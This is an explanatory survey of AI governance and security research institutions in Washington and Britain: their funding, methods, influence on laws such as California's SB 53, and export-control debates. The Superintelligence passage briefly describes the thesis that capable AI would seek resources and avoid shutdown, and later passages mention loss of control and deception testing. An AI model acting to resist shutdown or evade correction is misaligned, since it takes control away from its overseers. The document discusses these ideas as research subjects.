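# Who researches AI security and governance, and where: think tanks, institutes and their geography

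## What AI governance research is and how it reaches policymakers

AI governance consists of the laws, standards, company policies and international agreements that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence (AI). The term also covers research on those rules, done mainly at think tanks, universities, government bodies and AI companies. The best-known groups in Washington include the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and RAND. In Britain, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) grew out of work at Oxford. Researchers at these groups publish reports, brief officials and testify to legislatures, and some later take government jobs.

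AI security is a narrower term that means protecting AI systems from theft and attack, and protecting the public from serious misuse of them. In Washington it also refers to how AI affects national security, especially military strength and competition with China.

### Governance questions and security questions

A typical governance question is who may train a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time), and on what terms. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training began, including a way to shut the whole system down, and would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The state's 2025 law, SB 53, lets anyone train a model but places duties on developers of the largest ones. A developer that uses more than 10^26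 computing operations to train a model must publish basic facts about it, and one that also has annual revenue over $500 million must publish its plan for managing catastrophic risks. Researchers who work on such rules disagree about where to set the threshold, who should check compliance and how much regulation a small company can bear.

A typical security question is how a company can keep thieves from stealing its model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does. Anyone who copies the weights has, in effect, the model. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* set out a framework for protecting them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), also from RAND, extended the framework to the know-how behind the models, which is harder to protect because it can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. It counted 44 ways of attack in nine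 categories and proposed five levels of protection, each building on the one below. About two weeks later, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) described a building designed to withstand the most advanced state attackers, with "data diodes" that let information flow in only one direction. This work requires engineers and people who know how spies operate, and it needs little of the legal and economic argument that a training threshold requires.

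The two fields overlap wherever a rule requires a security measure. SB 53 requires the largest developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights. The US defence act for fiscal year 2026 combines the two fields more thoroughly. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, of the Institute for Law & AI, counted nearly two dozen AI provisions in it and explained that the act attracts them because it is one of the few bills that Congress must pass every year. *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025), by Apollo Research, which tests frontier models for deceptive behaviour, identifies seven provisions relevant to security. Section 1512 orders a Pentagon-wide policy against model tampering, data leaks and jailbreaks, which is security in the first sense. Section 1535 sets up a committee to decide how the Pentagon should evaluate and oversee systems that approach artificial general intelligence, which is a governance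 question despite the military setting.

The national-security sense of "AI security" is clearest in the fight over chips. In early December 2026, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills, including the Chip Security Act, to the next defence package. All three aim to limit China's access to advanced chips or the machines that make them. A think tank with an "AI security" programme may therefore be working on securing data centres, export controls, or both.

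### Who does the research

Five types of organisation produce most AI governance research. They differ in who funds them, and so in who can tell the researchers what to study.

| Type | Who pays | Who sets the agenda | Who reads the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think tank | Foundations, individual donors, companies, government contracts | Its own leadership, within what funders will support | Legislative staff, officials, journalists |
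| University centre | The university, research grants, gifts | Its director and academic staff | Other academics, then officials |
| Federally funded research centre | A US government agency, under a long-term contract | The agency and the centre together | The agency first, and sometimes only the agency |
| Government institute | Taxpayers, through a ministry or department | The ministry or department | Officials, and the companies whose models the institute tests |
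| Company policy team | The company | The company's management | Legislators, regulators, customers |

Some organisations do not fit a single row. RAND runs several federally funded centres and also does research paid for by other clients and donors. CSET is part of a university but writes for government as a think tank does, and scholars classify it differently depending on their purpose. The definition of a think tank that political scientists use most covers permanent bodies that produce policy research, whether affiliated or independent, so it can include CSET. But *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the US Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings of 2023 and 2024, lists the CSET witness, Helen Toner, under academia and, formerly, the tech industry. Most of the other witnesses it lists were company executives or professors.

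Company teams have a stronger conflict of interest than the other four types, since a new rule would bind their employer. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that an industry facing regulation has an interest in obscuring the evidence to delay action. It points out that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta all ranked among the top 20 organisations by papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023. It also found that one article calling for more evidence before regulation had seventeen authors, five of whom had company ties that the article did not disclose. Such ties are a reason to check affiliations, but they do not make company research wrong, and for some questions, such as how a lab secures its own weights, only the company has the facts.

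### From a question to a law

*The longtermist AI governance landscape*, an overview written while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, divides the work into stages. Strategy researchers choose the goals, and tactics researchers look for plans to reach them. Policy developers turn a plan into a precise request, advocates take the request to whoever can grant it, and civil servants or companies carry it out. Later stages also inform earlier ones, as when an official explains that a proposal has no chance. One reader commented at the time that probably no idea in AI governance had yet passed through every stage.

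Since then at least one piece of research has come close, and its path is documented. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he objected that the bill lacked a basis in "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He then asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, to study the question. They worked with colleagues from their institutions and issued a draft in March 2025. CalMatters (2025), a Californian news outlet, reported that the draft was winning praise and predicted that it would be influential.

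Outside reviewers of the draft Californian report included Markus Anderljung of GovAI and Toner of CSET, two of the field's older centres. Advocacy groups also sent comments. Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) supported its comments with an index on which AI developers met an average of 37 of 100 transparency indicators in October 2023 and 58 in May 2024. The circle of experts was small enough that the index's first author, Rishi Bommasani, was also one of the report's two lead writers.

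*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) came out in its final version on 17 June 2025. It set out eight principles and took no position on any bill. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, then worked parts of the report into SB 53, which he had introduced that January.

Legislators rarely read long expert reports themselves, and this one reached them through a briefing by their own staff. The briefing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), pairs passages from the report with the matching parts of the bill. For example, the experts had recommended that developers be required to report harmful incidents and that users be able to report them voluntarily. The bill gave developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives were at imminent risk, and created a way for the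 public to report incidents too.

The Assembly's privacy committee heard testimony on the bill on 11 September 2025. According to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), the chair allowed two witnesses a side and two minutes each. Neither of the witnesses for the bill had helped write the report. Both came from advocacy groups that sponsored the bill, and one of them, Adam Billen of Encode, credited the governor's working group with much of the consensus behind it. A representative of the AI company Anthropic registered support, while several trade associations still wanted changes. The committee passed the bill by 12 votes to 1, and it became law on 29 September.

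In the opening findings of the enacted version, AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature praises the working group's principles and repeats several of them almost word for word. The experts had named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as key instruments for transparency, but the matching finding leaves out third-party evaluations. To meet opponents' objections, the bill's backers had also removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, so developers need only disclose how far they used outside evaluators. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.

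The experts had also warned that any fixed threshold would become outdated, and had asked for a way to change the measure itself. An earlier draft let the attorney general adjust who the law covers. Under the final text, the Department of Technology recommends updates, which take effect only if the legislature adopts them, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

Whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster were already in SB 1047 before the working group existed, so they did not originate with the report. The report probably supplied reasons that the governor, who had asked for them, could accept, and wording that the bill's author could borrow. Bargaining with industry settled how strong the duties would be.

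The influence of most research is harder to trace than this. Apollo Research noted that parts of the 2026 defence act closely matched ideas in a memorandum on testing military AI that it had published earlier in 2025. Those ideas also appeared in the Pentagon's existing ethical principles and the White House's AI plan, so the match alone is not enough to establish where Congress got them.

### How often governments cite think tanks

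*The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (Kim, Furnas and Wang, 2026) analyses policy research in general, using about 2 million US policy documents published between 1998 and September 2021 by 231 think tanks and more than 100 government organisations. It counts 81,163 citations in government documents to documents from other government bodies, intergovernmental organisations or think tanks. It classes a cited document as "science-based" if it refers to at least one scientific publication, which is a low bar. Of the citations, 32,219 went to science-based documents and 48,944 to others.

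Cited documents that used no science usually came from other government bodies, while those that did came most often from think tanks, followed by government and then intergovernmental organisations. In Congress, think tanks made up nearly 58% of the science-based citations. They were the top source in 13 of 17 policy areas but only 8 of 22 scientific fields, though those 8 fields made up about 56% of the citations.

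The same study tested whether the party in control of a chamber affects which think tanks its committees cite. It estimated that the odds of a House committee document citing a left-leaning think tank were about 50% higher under Democratic control, and the odds of it citing a right-leaning one about 20% lower. In the Senate, Democratic control raised the odds of citing a left-leaning think tank by nearly 40% but had no reliable effect on citations of right-leaning ones. Citations of non-ideological think tanks, a group in which the study classes RAND, did not shift clearly with party control in either chamber. This gives research groups that hope to keep their readers after an election a reason to avoid aligning with either side.

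These findings are not specific to AI. The data cover every policy area, from health to crime, and stop more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, so they miss almost all of the recent growth in AI policy. The comparison had no categories for university centres or companies, so "most often" ranks only three types of source. The definition of a think tank also excludes ad hoc commissions, so the Californian working group would not have counted as one. The documents come from Overton, a commercial index that defines policy documents broadly. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (2026) cautions that researchers still need to examine how unevenly Overton's reference data are spread.

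Citations also capture only documented influence. Kim and colleagues list the channels that their data do not cover: private briefings, lobbying, media attention, social networks and staff who move between think tanks and government. Several of these work best for people who can meet an official at short notice, which gives groups with offices near a capital an advantage.

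## The Washington institutions: CSET, CNAS, CSIS and RAND

CSET, CNAS, CSIS and RAND all have offices in or near Washington, and all four came to AI through national security. CSET is the youngest and the only one founded specifically to study emerging technology. The other three had studied defence and foreign policy for years before they added AI programmes. CSET mostly collects data about China, while RAND relies on engineering and war planning. CNAS and CSIS mainly write policy papers for readers who already follow the debate.

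### CSET and the Chinese military's contracts

Georgetown University opened CSET in January 2019 inside its Walsh School of Foreign Service, with $55 million in start-up funding, mainly from the foundation now called Coefficient Giving. The first director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, and later became president of RAND. Dewey Murdick, who came from the Department of Homeland Security, led the centre from 2021. CSET (2025) named Helen Toner, who had worked there since its founding, as interim executive director from 2 September 2025. By July 2026, CSET's *Our Team* listed her as executive director.

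That staff list had 56 names in July 2026, or 49 without the non-resident fellows and affiliates. Eleven of the 49 were data scientists, data analysts or software engineers, and one managed translation. CSET's translators put Chinese policy documents into English and post them free. Its data staff maintain public tools such as the Map of Science, which groups research papers into clusters to show which fields are active, and the Supply Chain Explorer, which tracks what China can and cannot yet make in semiconductors. CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists seven research teams. Six cover military applications, cybersecurity, biotechnology, governance, the workforce and data, and the seventh, "Peer Watch", follows China's pursuit of foreign technology and of artificial general intelligence.

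In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) investigated who sells AI to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Military-civil fusion is Beijing's policy of drawing civilian companies and universities into defence work. American officials often cite it as a reason to restrict exports to China, but little public data showed how far it had gone.

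The PLA publishes notices when it awards some of its contracts. The researchers used keyword searches and a large language model to find 2,857 notices from January 2023 to December 2024 that concerned AI or autonomous systems, including drones, translation software and logistics. They used more language models to extract the value, bidders and winner from each notice, and checked a sample by hand. They found 1,560 organisations that had won at least one contract. They looked closely at the 338 that had won two or more, after crediting a subsidiary's contracts to its parent if the subsidiary named one on its website.

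The old defence suppliers still led. Of the fifteen organisations with the most contracts, eleven were state-owned companies or research institutions tied to the defence sector. China Electronics Technology Group, a state company that makes radars and drones, won 90 contracts. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes won 92, and seven universities known as the Seven Sons of National Defence together won 114.

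But 243 of the 338 were companies that reported no state ownership, which McFaul and colleagues call nontraditional vendors. They won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions. Their contracts averaged $170,048, against $747,340 for the state-owned companies, which collected far more money in total ($242.9 million against $100.8 million). Two-thirds of the nontraditional vendors were less than about 15 years old. Some civilian universities with no well-documented links to the defence sector also won contracts with clear military uses.

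The report labels companies "nontraditional" based on what they disclose about themselves, and it acknowledges that many probably have informal or hidden ties to the state. The vendor with the most contracts, iFlytek Digital, is formally private but hardly new to government work. Until 2021 it belonged to iFlytek, a speech-recognition company that helped build China's surveillance systems and that Washington put on its export blacklist in 2019. When iFlytek sold its shares, its own executives were among the new owners.

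The dataset is also missing classified contracts and a batch of notices from January to April 2023. Contracts with a stated value totaled $535.5 million over two years, a tiny fraction of a military budget of several hundred billion dollars a year. The number of notices from May to December rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024, an increase of about 20%, though the report gives it as 16%. State companies, research institutions and nontraditional vendors each won a little over 60% of the contracts they bid for. Each notice lists only the three strongest bids, so firms that lost badly do not appear, and the similar win rates may not reflect fair competition.

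McFaul and colleagues wrote in the report that they could not tell whether Beijing's fusion policy had caused the pattern. A month later, McFaul and Bresnick went further in *Foreign Policy*, writing that their data left "little doubt" that fusion had become a reality. The data show that civilian firms sell AI to the PLA, but not how many would have done so without the policy, because the study has no comparable figures from before it.

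CSET credits the study with informing congressional oversight of chip exports. The *Wall Street Journal* ran it as an exclusive, and John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), gave the keynote at CSET's October 2025 conference on the study. Three months later, Moolenaar wrote to the Commerce Department on the same subject. His letter (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026) does not cite CSET. For its evidence about the PLA, it relies on two other Washington think tanks, the Jamestown Foundation and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD).

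Moolenaar also drew a harder conclusion than CSET had, arguing that military-civil fusion makes it impossible to tell commercial from military entities and that chip sales to apparently civilian buyers in China will inevitably break the rules on military use. McFaul and colleagues had asked for case-by-case safeguards that would leave room for harmless cooperation. Bresnick, discussing the findings in CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*, complained of momentum toward a "sledgehammer approach because it's easy".

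CSET has published a series of studies based on the same kind of source. An earlier one estimated that the PLA spent roughly as much on AI as the US military did, and CSET posted the raw contract data so that others could check it. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of requests for proposals instead of contract awards, because requests show what the PLA wants before anyone has built it. They covered decision-support systems for commanders, better sensors and software that fuses data from many sources. Many of the requested projects may fail, however.

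The method works only as long as China keeps publishing. In May 2023, press reports linked new Chinese limits on foreign access to public data to studies by CSET and similar groups. Researchers also face legal risk. Anna Puglisi, who wrote a CSET report on the Chinese genomics company BGI, testified in 2024 that BGI had threatened to sue for libel. Georgetown had at first refused to cover the legal costs. After the testimony, a representative said that the university stood fully behind the report. Hudson Institute's *America's AI Challenge*, a conference programme, lists Puglisi as a fellow at RAND.

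The clearest example of CSET's influence is the career of Saif Khan, who studied AI chips there in its first years, when few people in Washington were interested in them. According to Schneider's *The Case for DUV Controls*, Khan then worked at the National Security Council and the Commerce Department, under both Biden and Trump, and helped write the export controls now in force. Schneider, who hosts a policy podcast, admires Khan, so the account is friendly, but the sequence of jobs is clear. Khan explains this influence by saying that CSET had time to think, and so had ideas "on the shelf" when officials finally wanted them. Khan thinks the daily flood of AI news now leaves think tanks little time for that sort of research.

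### RAND and the protection of models

RAND began at the end of the Second World War as a research project for the US Army Air Forces and became an independent non-profit in 1948. Most of its work is not about AI. Its AI research is mainly done at the RAND Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST). RAND formed CAST on 1 October 2025 by merging its Technology and Security Policy Center, which studied how technologies with both civilian and military uses change competition between states, with its Meselson Center, which worked on biological threats. In November 2026, RAND's *Staff* listed Sella Nevo as CAST's founding director, with Bill Zito in charge of AI policy, Erich Devendorf of AI security and Steph Guerra of the overlap between AI and biology.

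RAND runs research centres for the Pentagon, but it says that CAST's researchers start much of their work themselves and that donors pay for it. In that respect CAST resembles an ordinary think tank. It has eight research areas, most of which need technical staff. Researchers in one area measure how much compute frontier models require, and those in another study AI's demand for electricity. Canary, a project CAST runs with the model evaluator METR, tests frontier models for biological risk. CAST is also trying to build "AI analysts" that could do CAST's research at machine speed.

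Nevo established the centre's reputation with *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which identified 38 ways an attacker might steal a model's weights and sorted defences into five levels by the kind of attacker they should stop. The lowest level should stop amateurs, the middle ones criminal gangs and insiders, and the highest a top-priority operation by the most capable states. This gives companies and regulators a common scale for describing a lab's security, since a lab that keeps out criminals may still be open to a foreign intelligence service. RAND expected the top level to take years and to need government help, which is partly why its later reports covered data-centre design.

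RAND did a similar sorting exercise for AI tools used in biology. With the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, it examined more than 1,100 publicly available tools from 76 countries and chose 57 that represented the frontier for close study. The *Global Risk Index for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* rates each of the 57 on what it can do, how someone might misuse it, how easily people can get it and how mature it is. It puts 13 tools in a red group that needs action first, 15 in an amber group that calls for case-by-case review, and the other 29 in a group of lower concern. About half of the 57 were therefore flagged, but that proportion can't be applied to the other tools, because the researchers chose the 57 for being advanced.

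The red group is hard to address because many of its tools are fully open source, and nobody can recall software that people have already downloaded. The researchers therefore focused their advice on the stage before release, when developers should assess a new tool for misuse and funders should pay for safeguards. The index also needs regular updating because the field moves quickly.

Other RAND work from the same months shows how broadly the centre defines security. One report listed 66 barriers to expanding the US power grid and estimated that removing them could free 92 to 297 gigawatts by 2030, depending heavily on which reforms happen. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak examined six ways AI could cause a major war, including a preventive attack on a rival about to pull ahead and bad advice from AI systems that leaders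 trust too much. They judged that none was likely to lead to a major war, since nuclear deterrence and leaders' usual caution would still apply.

By 2026 the centre was studying more extreme scenarios. RAND's *The Center on AI, Security, and Technology* features an August wargame about AI in a future conflict between the United States and China, and a September paper on American strategy for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The paper discusses how the United States could gain a geopolitical advantage from superintelligence and cope with the uncertainty it would bring.

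### CNAS and the count of smuggled chips

Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy founded CNAS in 2007, and both took senior posts in the Obama administration two years later. CNAS has no parent body. Richard Fontaine, a former foreign policy adviser to Senator John McCain, became chief executive in 2019. The Technology and National Security Program, which Vivek Chilukuri directed as of 2025, does most of the AI work. The programme writes about military AI, biotechnology, the computing industry and especially export controls.

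CNAS's best-known recent figure is an estimate of how many AI chips are smuggled into China. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but dealers have evaded the rules, for example by routing chips through other countries. In the CNAS report *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024.

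The range is wide because the trade is hidden, but its two ends support very different policies. Ten thousand smuggled chips would be a limited leak. Several hundred thousand could supply several of the largest data centres in China, which would mean the controls were failing at their main task. On 8 December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a ring that exported at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. If each chip cost about $30,000, that ring alone moved more than 5,000. This rough check suggests that the low end of the estimate is cautious, but it is little help in judging the high end.

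Within hours of that announcement, President Trump approved the sale of H200 chips to China, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. In a letter of 12 January published by Rep. Amo's office (2026), members of Congress challenging the decision quoted the CNAS range to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as proof of Chinese demand for American computing power. They asked what analysis the department had done before loosening the rules and whether it had consulted the Pentagon.

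The letter is an example of how officials tend to use a think tank's number. The members gave the range in a single sentence and did not discuss how Grunewald and Fist had arrived at it. Someone with a different view of export controls, such as a chip seller, could draw the opposite lesson and argue that if smugglers already bring in hundreds of thousands of chips, legal and taxed exports are better than illegal ones.

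### CSIS and the argument over chip exports

CSIS is the most traditional of the four. David Abshire and the retired admiral Arleigh Burke founded it at Georgetown University in 1962, and it left the university in 1987. John Hamre, a former deputy defence secretary, became its president in 2000. Its AI work is based in the Wadhwani AI Center. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, directed the center until Aalok Mehta took over in 2025. CSIS covers all of foreign policy, so the AI staff can draw on colleagues who specialise in trade, energy and Asian security.

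Export controls are a main subject here too. In *AI Diffusion Framework: Securing U.S. AI Leadership While Preempting Strategic Drift*, CSIS assessed the Biden administration's January 2025 rule, which would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May. In July, Nvidia announced it would apply to resume sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip it had designed for that market. Moolenaar objected in a letter to Lutnick (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025), citing the CSIS paper for the claim that American companies would deploy more than 14 million AI chips that year.

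Moolenaar set this figure against testimony from a Commerce official that Huawei could make about 200,000 advanced chips in 2025. The apparent gap of seventy to one compares unlike things, since one number covers every chip that a whole country's companies install and the other covers a single Chinese manufacturer's output. Chinese companies also run chips they bought from Nvidia. The footnote misdates the CSIS paper to July 2024, six months before the government issued the rule that the paper discusses.

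Moolenaar also cited the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that works on innovation policy. US rules forbid using American chips in Chinese supercomputers above a certain size, and the institute had calculated that about 4,550 H20s would exceed that limit. Moolenaar argued that the Chinese company Tencent had almost certainly exceeded it when training one of its models. This is a stronger use of research than the 14 million figure because an official can check it against a legal threshold.

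Some CSIS commentary takes a broad view of national security. After Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, Gonawela (2026) argued in *The Nvidia Controversy Should Put Corporations on High Alert* that companies at the centre of US-China competition should treat protecting their executives and planning for their sudden departure as national security issues. Nvidia reinstated Huang a week after the piece appeared.

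### What the four treat as the problem

| Institution | AI programme | Typical method | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | The whole centre | Chinese documents and large datasets | China's military and technical progress, and how the US military adopts AI |
| RAND | Center on AI, Security, and Technology | Security engineering, risk indexes, wargames | Theft of models, biological misuse, war between great powers |
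| CNAS | Technology and National Security Program | Policy reports and estimates | Export controls and their enforcement, military AI |
| CSIS | Wadhwani AI Center | Policy papers and commentary | Export controls and American leadership in AI |

All four programmes work on competition with China, and their most visible effect has been on export controls. The central disagreement is whether the controls slow China down or push it to build its own industry. Huang told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that China was going to win the AI race, though he softened the remark soon afterwards. FDD (2026) replied in testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee that China's leaders were much less confident. It quoted Xi Jinping telling the Politburo to "face up to the gap" in core AI technologies, and calling in October 2025 for "extraordinary measures" to close it.

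Xi's words are good evidence that the shortage is real. They also fit Huang's argument, since a government that wants to stop depending on foreign suppliers would take extraordinary measures. Khan's new think tank, the Center for Technology and Statecraft, tries to settle the question by studying the machines that make chips. According to Schneider, its first major report projects that if exports of chipmaking tools stopped today, China could be making about one-hundredth as many AI chips as the United States by the mid-2030s. That projection depends on how quickly Chinese firms learn to build such tools, which is very hard to forecast a decade ahead.

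Work on catastrophic misuse is most established at RAND, because of the biologists who came from the Meselson Center. Loss of control, the danger that people might no longer be able to correct or stop an AI system, gets less attention, though more than it used to. CSET held a closed workshop in summer 2025 on AI systems that do AI research. Toner wrote afterwards that insiders talked about the subject constantly and policymakers hardly at all, and she made the security of frontier AI one of the centre's four priorities for 2026. As of September 2026, CSET's job advertisement for a *National Security Applications of AI Research Lead* described another area of work, on how the United States, its allies and its competitors can use AI effectively. Helping a military adopt AI quickly is compatible with warning that frontier AI may escape control, but the two aims can divide a small staff's attention.

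The focus on national security leaves out some subjects and changes how others are treated. CSET has a workforce team, for instance, but its stated interest is labour markets "critical to U.S. competitiveness and security", which is a different question from whether AI makes a call-centre job worse. Three CSET researchers defended artists and workers in the *National Interest*, but their argument was based on competition between firms. They said companies that respect creative rights and support human work would attract better staff.

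Discrimination by automated systems, privacy and the market power of AI companies fit this frame badly, because the harm often falls on Americans and an American firm often causes it. People elsewhere usually enter the analysis as rivals, allies or customers. Research on chip smuggling is little help to a Kenyan or Brazilian official deciding how to regulate a chatbot. The narrow focus is understandable, since Congress pays attention to China, defence bills pass every year, and a small institute has to choose its topics. But a reader who knew the field only through these four institutions would conclude that AI governance is mostly about which country gets ahead.

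### Other American groups

Several smaller organisations work on the same problems as the four. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, where Grunewald works, grew out of the research charity Rethink Priorities in 2023 and focuses on frontier AI, including chip smuggling and the security of AI companies. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) studies the legal side. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, its core staff grew from 20 to 28 during the year, and applications to its seasonal fellowship were 9.5 times the 2024 figure. Its director, Christoph Winter, advised the European AI Office on the code of practice for general-purpose models and testified before the European Parliament. Its lawyers have developed the idea of "law-following AI", systems that would refuse to break the law even when their user told them to.

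The large general think tanks cover a wider range of topics. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, whose president helped lead California's working group on frontier AI, approaches AI through diplomacy and international agreements. The Brookings Institution, founded in 1916, publishes on AI in the economy, education and public services, as well as on security. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), founded in 2019, is a university centre far from Washington. It is best known for the AI Index, a yearly collection of data on research, investment, laws and public opinion that people on all sides of these debates cite.

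The AI Now Institute studies questions that the security institutions pass over, such as how a few large companies came to control AI and what that does to workers and the public. Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded it at New York University in 2017, and it later became independent. Its researchers think talk of a race with China can itself be a problem, because it gives the companies an argument against regulation at home. CSET's researchers have partly agreed. In *The Hill* in 2025, Jessica Ji, Vikram Venkatram and Mina Narayanan opposed a proposed federal ban on state AI laws, arguing that it would damage both innovation and national security.

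Groups on the political right gained importance with Trump's return to office. The Foundation for American Innovation, formerly the Lincoln Network, is enthusiastic about technology but worried about its political consequences. Its chief economist, Samuel Hammond, was on the Hudson Institute programme to discuss how democracies should respond to China's use of AI for political control. The America First Policy Institute, which former Trump officials set up in 2021, works on getting AI into government. One of its authors, Yusuf Mahmood, testified to Moolenaar's committee in April 2026 about distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. He described Chinese developers opening fraudulent accounts to query American models in bulk and collect training data.

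The right is divided over chip exports to China. Trump approved the H200 sales, while Moolenaar, a Republican committee chairman, had backed the earlier ban on the weaker H20 and wanted the new licences enforced strictly, even if that stopped the exports altogether. Both men say they want American dominance in AI, but one camp thinks it comes from the whole world using American chips and the other from keeping the best chips away from China.

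## Oxford, Cambridge and London: the Future of Humanity Institute, GovAI and their successors

The best-known British groups came to AI from philosophy, unlike the four Washington institutions, which came to it from defence and foreign policy. In 2005 the philosopher Nick Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford to study humanity's long-term prospects. It initially had funding for three years but stayed open for almost nineteen. Its former staff now work across the field on both sides of the Atlantic. They include Jason Matheny, CSET's first director and later president of RAND.

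### Big questions on a small grant

The money for FHI came from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who thought this century would be decisive for humanity. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a history that draws on interviews with former staff, reports that Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in the university's history. A small part of it paid for FHI. Sandberg, one of Bostrom's first hires, writes in the memoir *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that an ordinary grant was unlikely because academic funders prefer research that already has prestige, a track record and a home discipline, and FHI had none of these.

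At first the institute had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. Much of their work was on the ethics of human enhancement, such as drugs that sharpen the mind, because the European Union was funding a project on it. Sandberg admits that some of the early work may have been done more to satisfy the grants than to advance the mission. The institute's other main interest was existential risk, the risk that humanity will die out early or lose its long-term potential. In 2008 FHI held a conference on global catastrophes and published a book of essays on the same subject, covering asteroids, nuclear war, nanotechnology and AI. Existential risk was not yet an established academic subject, and many of the people interested in it first met at the conference.

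In 2009 Bostrom began writing a book on existential risk, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). Its argument relies on two claims from earlier papers by FHI researchers. The orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and goals are independent, so a highly capable system need not have goals that people would approve of. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that almost any goal gives a system reasons to gather resources and avoid shutdown. If both are right, a very capable machine with a badly chosen goal could be dangerous without malice.

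Eric Drexler, an engineer at FHI, did not accept this picture. He argued in 2019 that a large collection of AI services, each with a limited task, could deliver much of the benefit of superintelligence without one system that pursues its own goals. Companies have since built both limited services and agents that pursue goals, so the argument is not settled.

*Superintelligence* became a bestseller. Elon Musk praised it and became a donor. Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee in October 2015. According to Sandberg's figures, FHI's main funders gave it a little over £4 million in its first decade. In 2018 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, granted it £13.3 million from what was then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty. Just before the pandemic, about 40 people worked there, not counting interns and visitors.

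### How AI governance became a research field

By the mid-2010s some FHI researchers had concluded that a technical solution to AI safety might not be enough, because companies and governments would still have to adopt it. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, illustrated the difficulty with a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

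In the model, a team that is slightly behind can win by cutting safety precautions, and its rivals can respond by cutting theirs. Teams are most tempted to do this when they think a rival's victory would be almost as bad as a disaster. The danger can also rise when teams know more about each other's capabilities. The model is crude, since it has no regulators and treats safety only as something that slows a team down. But it gave researchers a reason to study which agreements or rules could change the teams' incentives.

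In 2017 the political scientist Allan Dafoe came to Oxford to set up FHI's Governance of AI Program, and in 2018 he published *AI Governance: A Research Agenda*, which listed the questions the new field should answer. Jeffrey Ding's report on China's AI capabilities came out the same year and corrected several common misconceptions about competition with the United States. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise in advance to share any enormous profits. Waqar Zaidi and Dafoe studied the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, for lessons that might apply to governing AI.

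FHI also helped make surveys of AI researchers routine. Respondents to a 2017 survey led by Katja Grace expected human-level AI within a few decades and gave some probability to extremely bad outcomes, including human extinction. Sandberg warns that the experts disagree and that there is good reason to doubt their forecasts, though the dates they give have moved closer with each later survey.

The best-known report from these years, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), grew out of a workshop on how criminals, terrorists and states might use AI for attacks. Helen Toner, who now runs CSET, was a co-author, as were Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic.

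### Why Oxford closed the institute

Oxford's philosophy faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020. Researchers left and the institute could not replace them. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and on 16 April 2024 the university closed FHI.

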